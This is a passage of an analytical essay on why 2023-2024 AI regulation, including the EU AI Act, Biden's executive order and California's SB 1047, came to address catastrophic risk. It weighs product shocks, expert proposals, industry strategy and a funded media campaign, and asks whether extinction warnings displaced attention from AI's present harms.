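Risto Uuk and Gabriele Mazzini differ in many ways in their accounts of the AI Act, but both give ChatGPT a large role. On this view, a sudden improvement in technology caused both the coverage and the laws. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a history of the coverage by three of its critics, gives this view some support. They recall that articles about the new products at first dealt with copyright and cheating by students, and they date the turning point to February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. That was more than a month before the pause letter, so a product had begun to frighten people before the campaigners did.

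This explanation does not easily account for rules on biological weapons or models that copy themselves. A politician who had seen the products' obvious faults, such as a chatbot inventing facts or helping a student cheat, would more likely have thought of labels and school policies. Someone had to connect the products with catastrophe, and journalists, company heads and specialists were all doing so.

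Another explanation, based on Kingdon's theory of policy windows, is that organised experts had proposals ready when politicians became interested. The institute's footnotes and RAND's part in the American order support this. It explains the content of the texts well but their timing poorly. In 2022 Whittlestone and colleagues had recommended monitoring computing power, but no government had made it compulsory. Politicians still needed a reason to want the proposals, and either the products or the warnings could have given them one.

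### Did the companies want the alarm?

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, has published a more suspicious account. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, begins with a 1953 meeting where the heads of American tobacco companies decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, which makes present harms seem small and lets them claim that only they can control their products.

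None of the executives who signed the pause letter paused AI development. Elon Musk, the best known of them, founded the AI company xAI the same year. In her September 2023 speech, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted.

But the facts do not fit a deliberate industry plan well. A non-profit organised the pause letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. They signed the extinction statement, but Meta's leaders did not, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out in its press release. The companies also did not all lobby for the same rules. Microsoft asked for rules on only the most capable models, which fits Kayser-Bril's theory. But Google opposed the EU's tier for those models, which it had no reason to do if talk of catastrophe was meant to steer legislators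 towards such rules.

Kayser-Bril also writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down the AI Act a few months after her speech, but the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. He offers no internal documents, and he thinks executives more likely noticed how powerful the story was and used it than agreed on a secret plan. That milder claim is believable, but it means the companies benefited from an alarm that others had started.

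### A funded campaign

Weiss-Blatt and two colleagues put more of the blame on campaigners and the press. They call the events of 2023 a technopanic, an intense public and political reaction to a new technology, and trace the funding behind it. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665.8 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues distinguish campaigners who believe in the danger from companies that warn of it to make their products seem powerful.

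In their account, the press spread the message because fear attracts readers and shrinking newsrooms have little time for careful work. A features editor at the Guardian reported that an article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as one on the best. Politicians then responded. American state legislators had introduced more than 90 bills on AI by midsummer 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024. These totals are weaker evidence than they appear, because they count a bill on faked videos the same as one on extinction.

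One of their examples suggests that a newspaper column led directly to a government appointment. In April 2023 the Financial Times published Ian Hogarth's "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", which Hogarth says was the newspaper's most-read story that day. Two months later, the British government put him in charge of its taskforce. The column may well have brought him to ministers' attention, but his earlier work on AI gave them another reason to choose him.

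Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes stronger claims in Techdirt's *2024* (2024). She writes that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, successfully pushed the EU to include general-purpose AI in its law, and that Dan Hendrycks worked with Scott Wiener on SB 1047. The claim about SB 1047 is well founded, since the political arm of Hendrycks's organisation sponsored the bill. It is doubtful that media panic explains the EU's decision, because EU governments had agreed to regulate general-purpose AI in November 2022, before the coverage began. If the institute helped to persuade them, it did so through ordinary lobbying.

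The campaigners also failed to get much of what they wanted. According to Techdirt, the Center for AI Safety proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, suggested capping computing power at 10^24. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 and Biden set his at 10^26, and both imposed duties on models above the threshold rather than banning them. The campaigners' funding evidently paid for staff and research and helped them get a hearing, but it did not let them dictate the rules.

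Thierer and Barkley work for the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, which favour light regulation, so they have an interest in presenting strict rules as a product of panic. Their funding figures could still be correct, and much of what they report about the press is plausible.

These explanations overlap, since a foundation can fund a sincere expert whose proposal a company then finds convenient. Some evidence would still favour one explanation over the others.

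| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| New products | Officials acted after ChatGPT but before the warnings | The British taskforce and the first suggestions by the EU rapporteurs fit |
| Older expert proposals | Provisions share details with proposals from before the coverage | Reports on large models and clusters fit; the exact thresholds came later |
| Company strategy | Internal messages about using alarm to avoid other rules | No such messages are public, and the companies' lobbying was divided |
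| Campaign through the press | Officials favoured the requests that got most coverage, or named an article as their reason | The pause failed; Hogarth's appointment is suggestive |

### Whether extinction talk displaced present harms

Critics of the warnings feared that politicians would neglect people AI was already harming. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League argued in October 2023 that stressing hypothetical dangers would shift money and legislative attention away from existing ones. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, who want less regulation than she does, agree with her on this point and write that existential risk gets most of the attention, but the news counts for 2022 to 2024 as a whole do not support that claim.

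The two sides' policies overlapped more than their arguments did. In its April paper, the Future of Life Institute discussed unfair credit scores, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and criminals who clone voices. Two measures that became law in the EU, labels on synthetic content and a duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine, would do little to prevent extinction. Many signatories of the pause letter also cared more about present problems. When Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories in 2023, most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe.

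If talk of extinction had pushed other harms aside, the texts would probably contain fewer protections against them than earlier drafts and policies did. The EU's negotiators kept the rules on high-risk uses when they added the systemic-risk tier, and also added a copyright rule. Biden's order covered discrimination, privacy and fraud at length. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2023 on workers' rights, faked images and privacy.

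SB 1047 dealt only with catastrophic harm, but one bill doesn't have to cover every harm. California already had an official studying the effects of deepfakes, and Colorado passed its law on AI discrimination while SB 1047 was under debate.

Funding for the critics also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's existing harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so these figures are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in funding than against a slow decline.

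The summit is the best evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said beforehand that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with the other harms. That is reasonable if those governments and bodies do so, but the British government was not preparing an AI law that would have dealt with them.

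The EU's later delay of its high-risk rules had practical causes that are enough to explain it, though it also looks like displacement. If the extinction warnings had been the reason, legislators would more likely have dropped those rules in December 2023, when the warnings were only months old.
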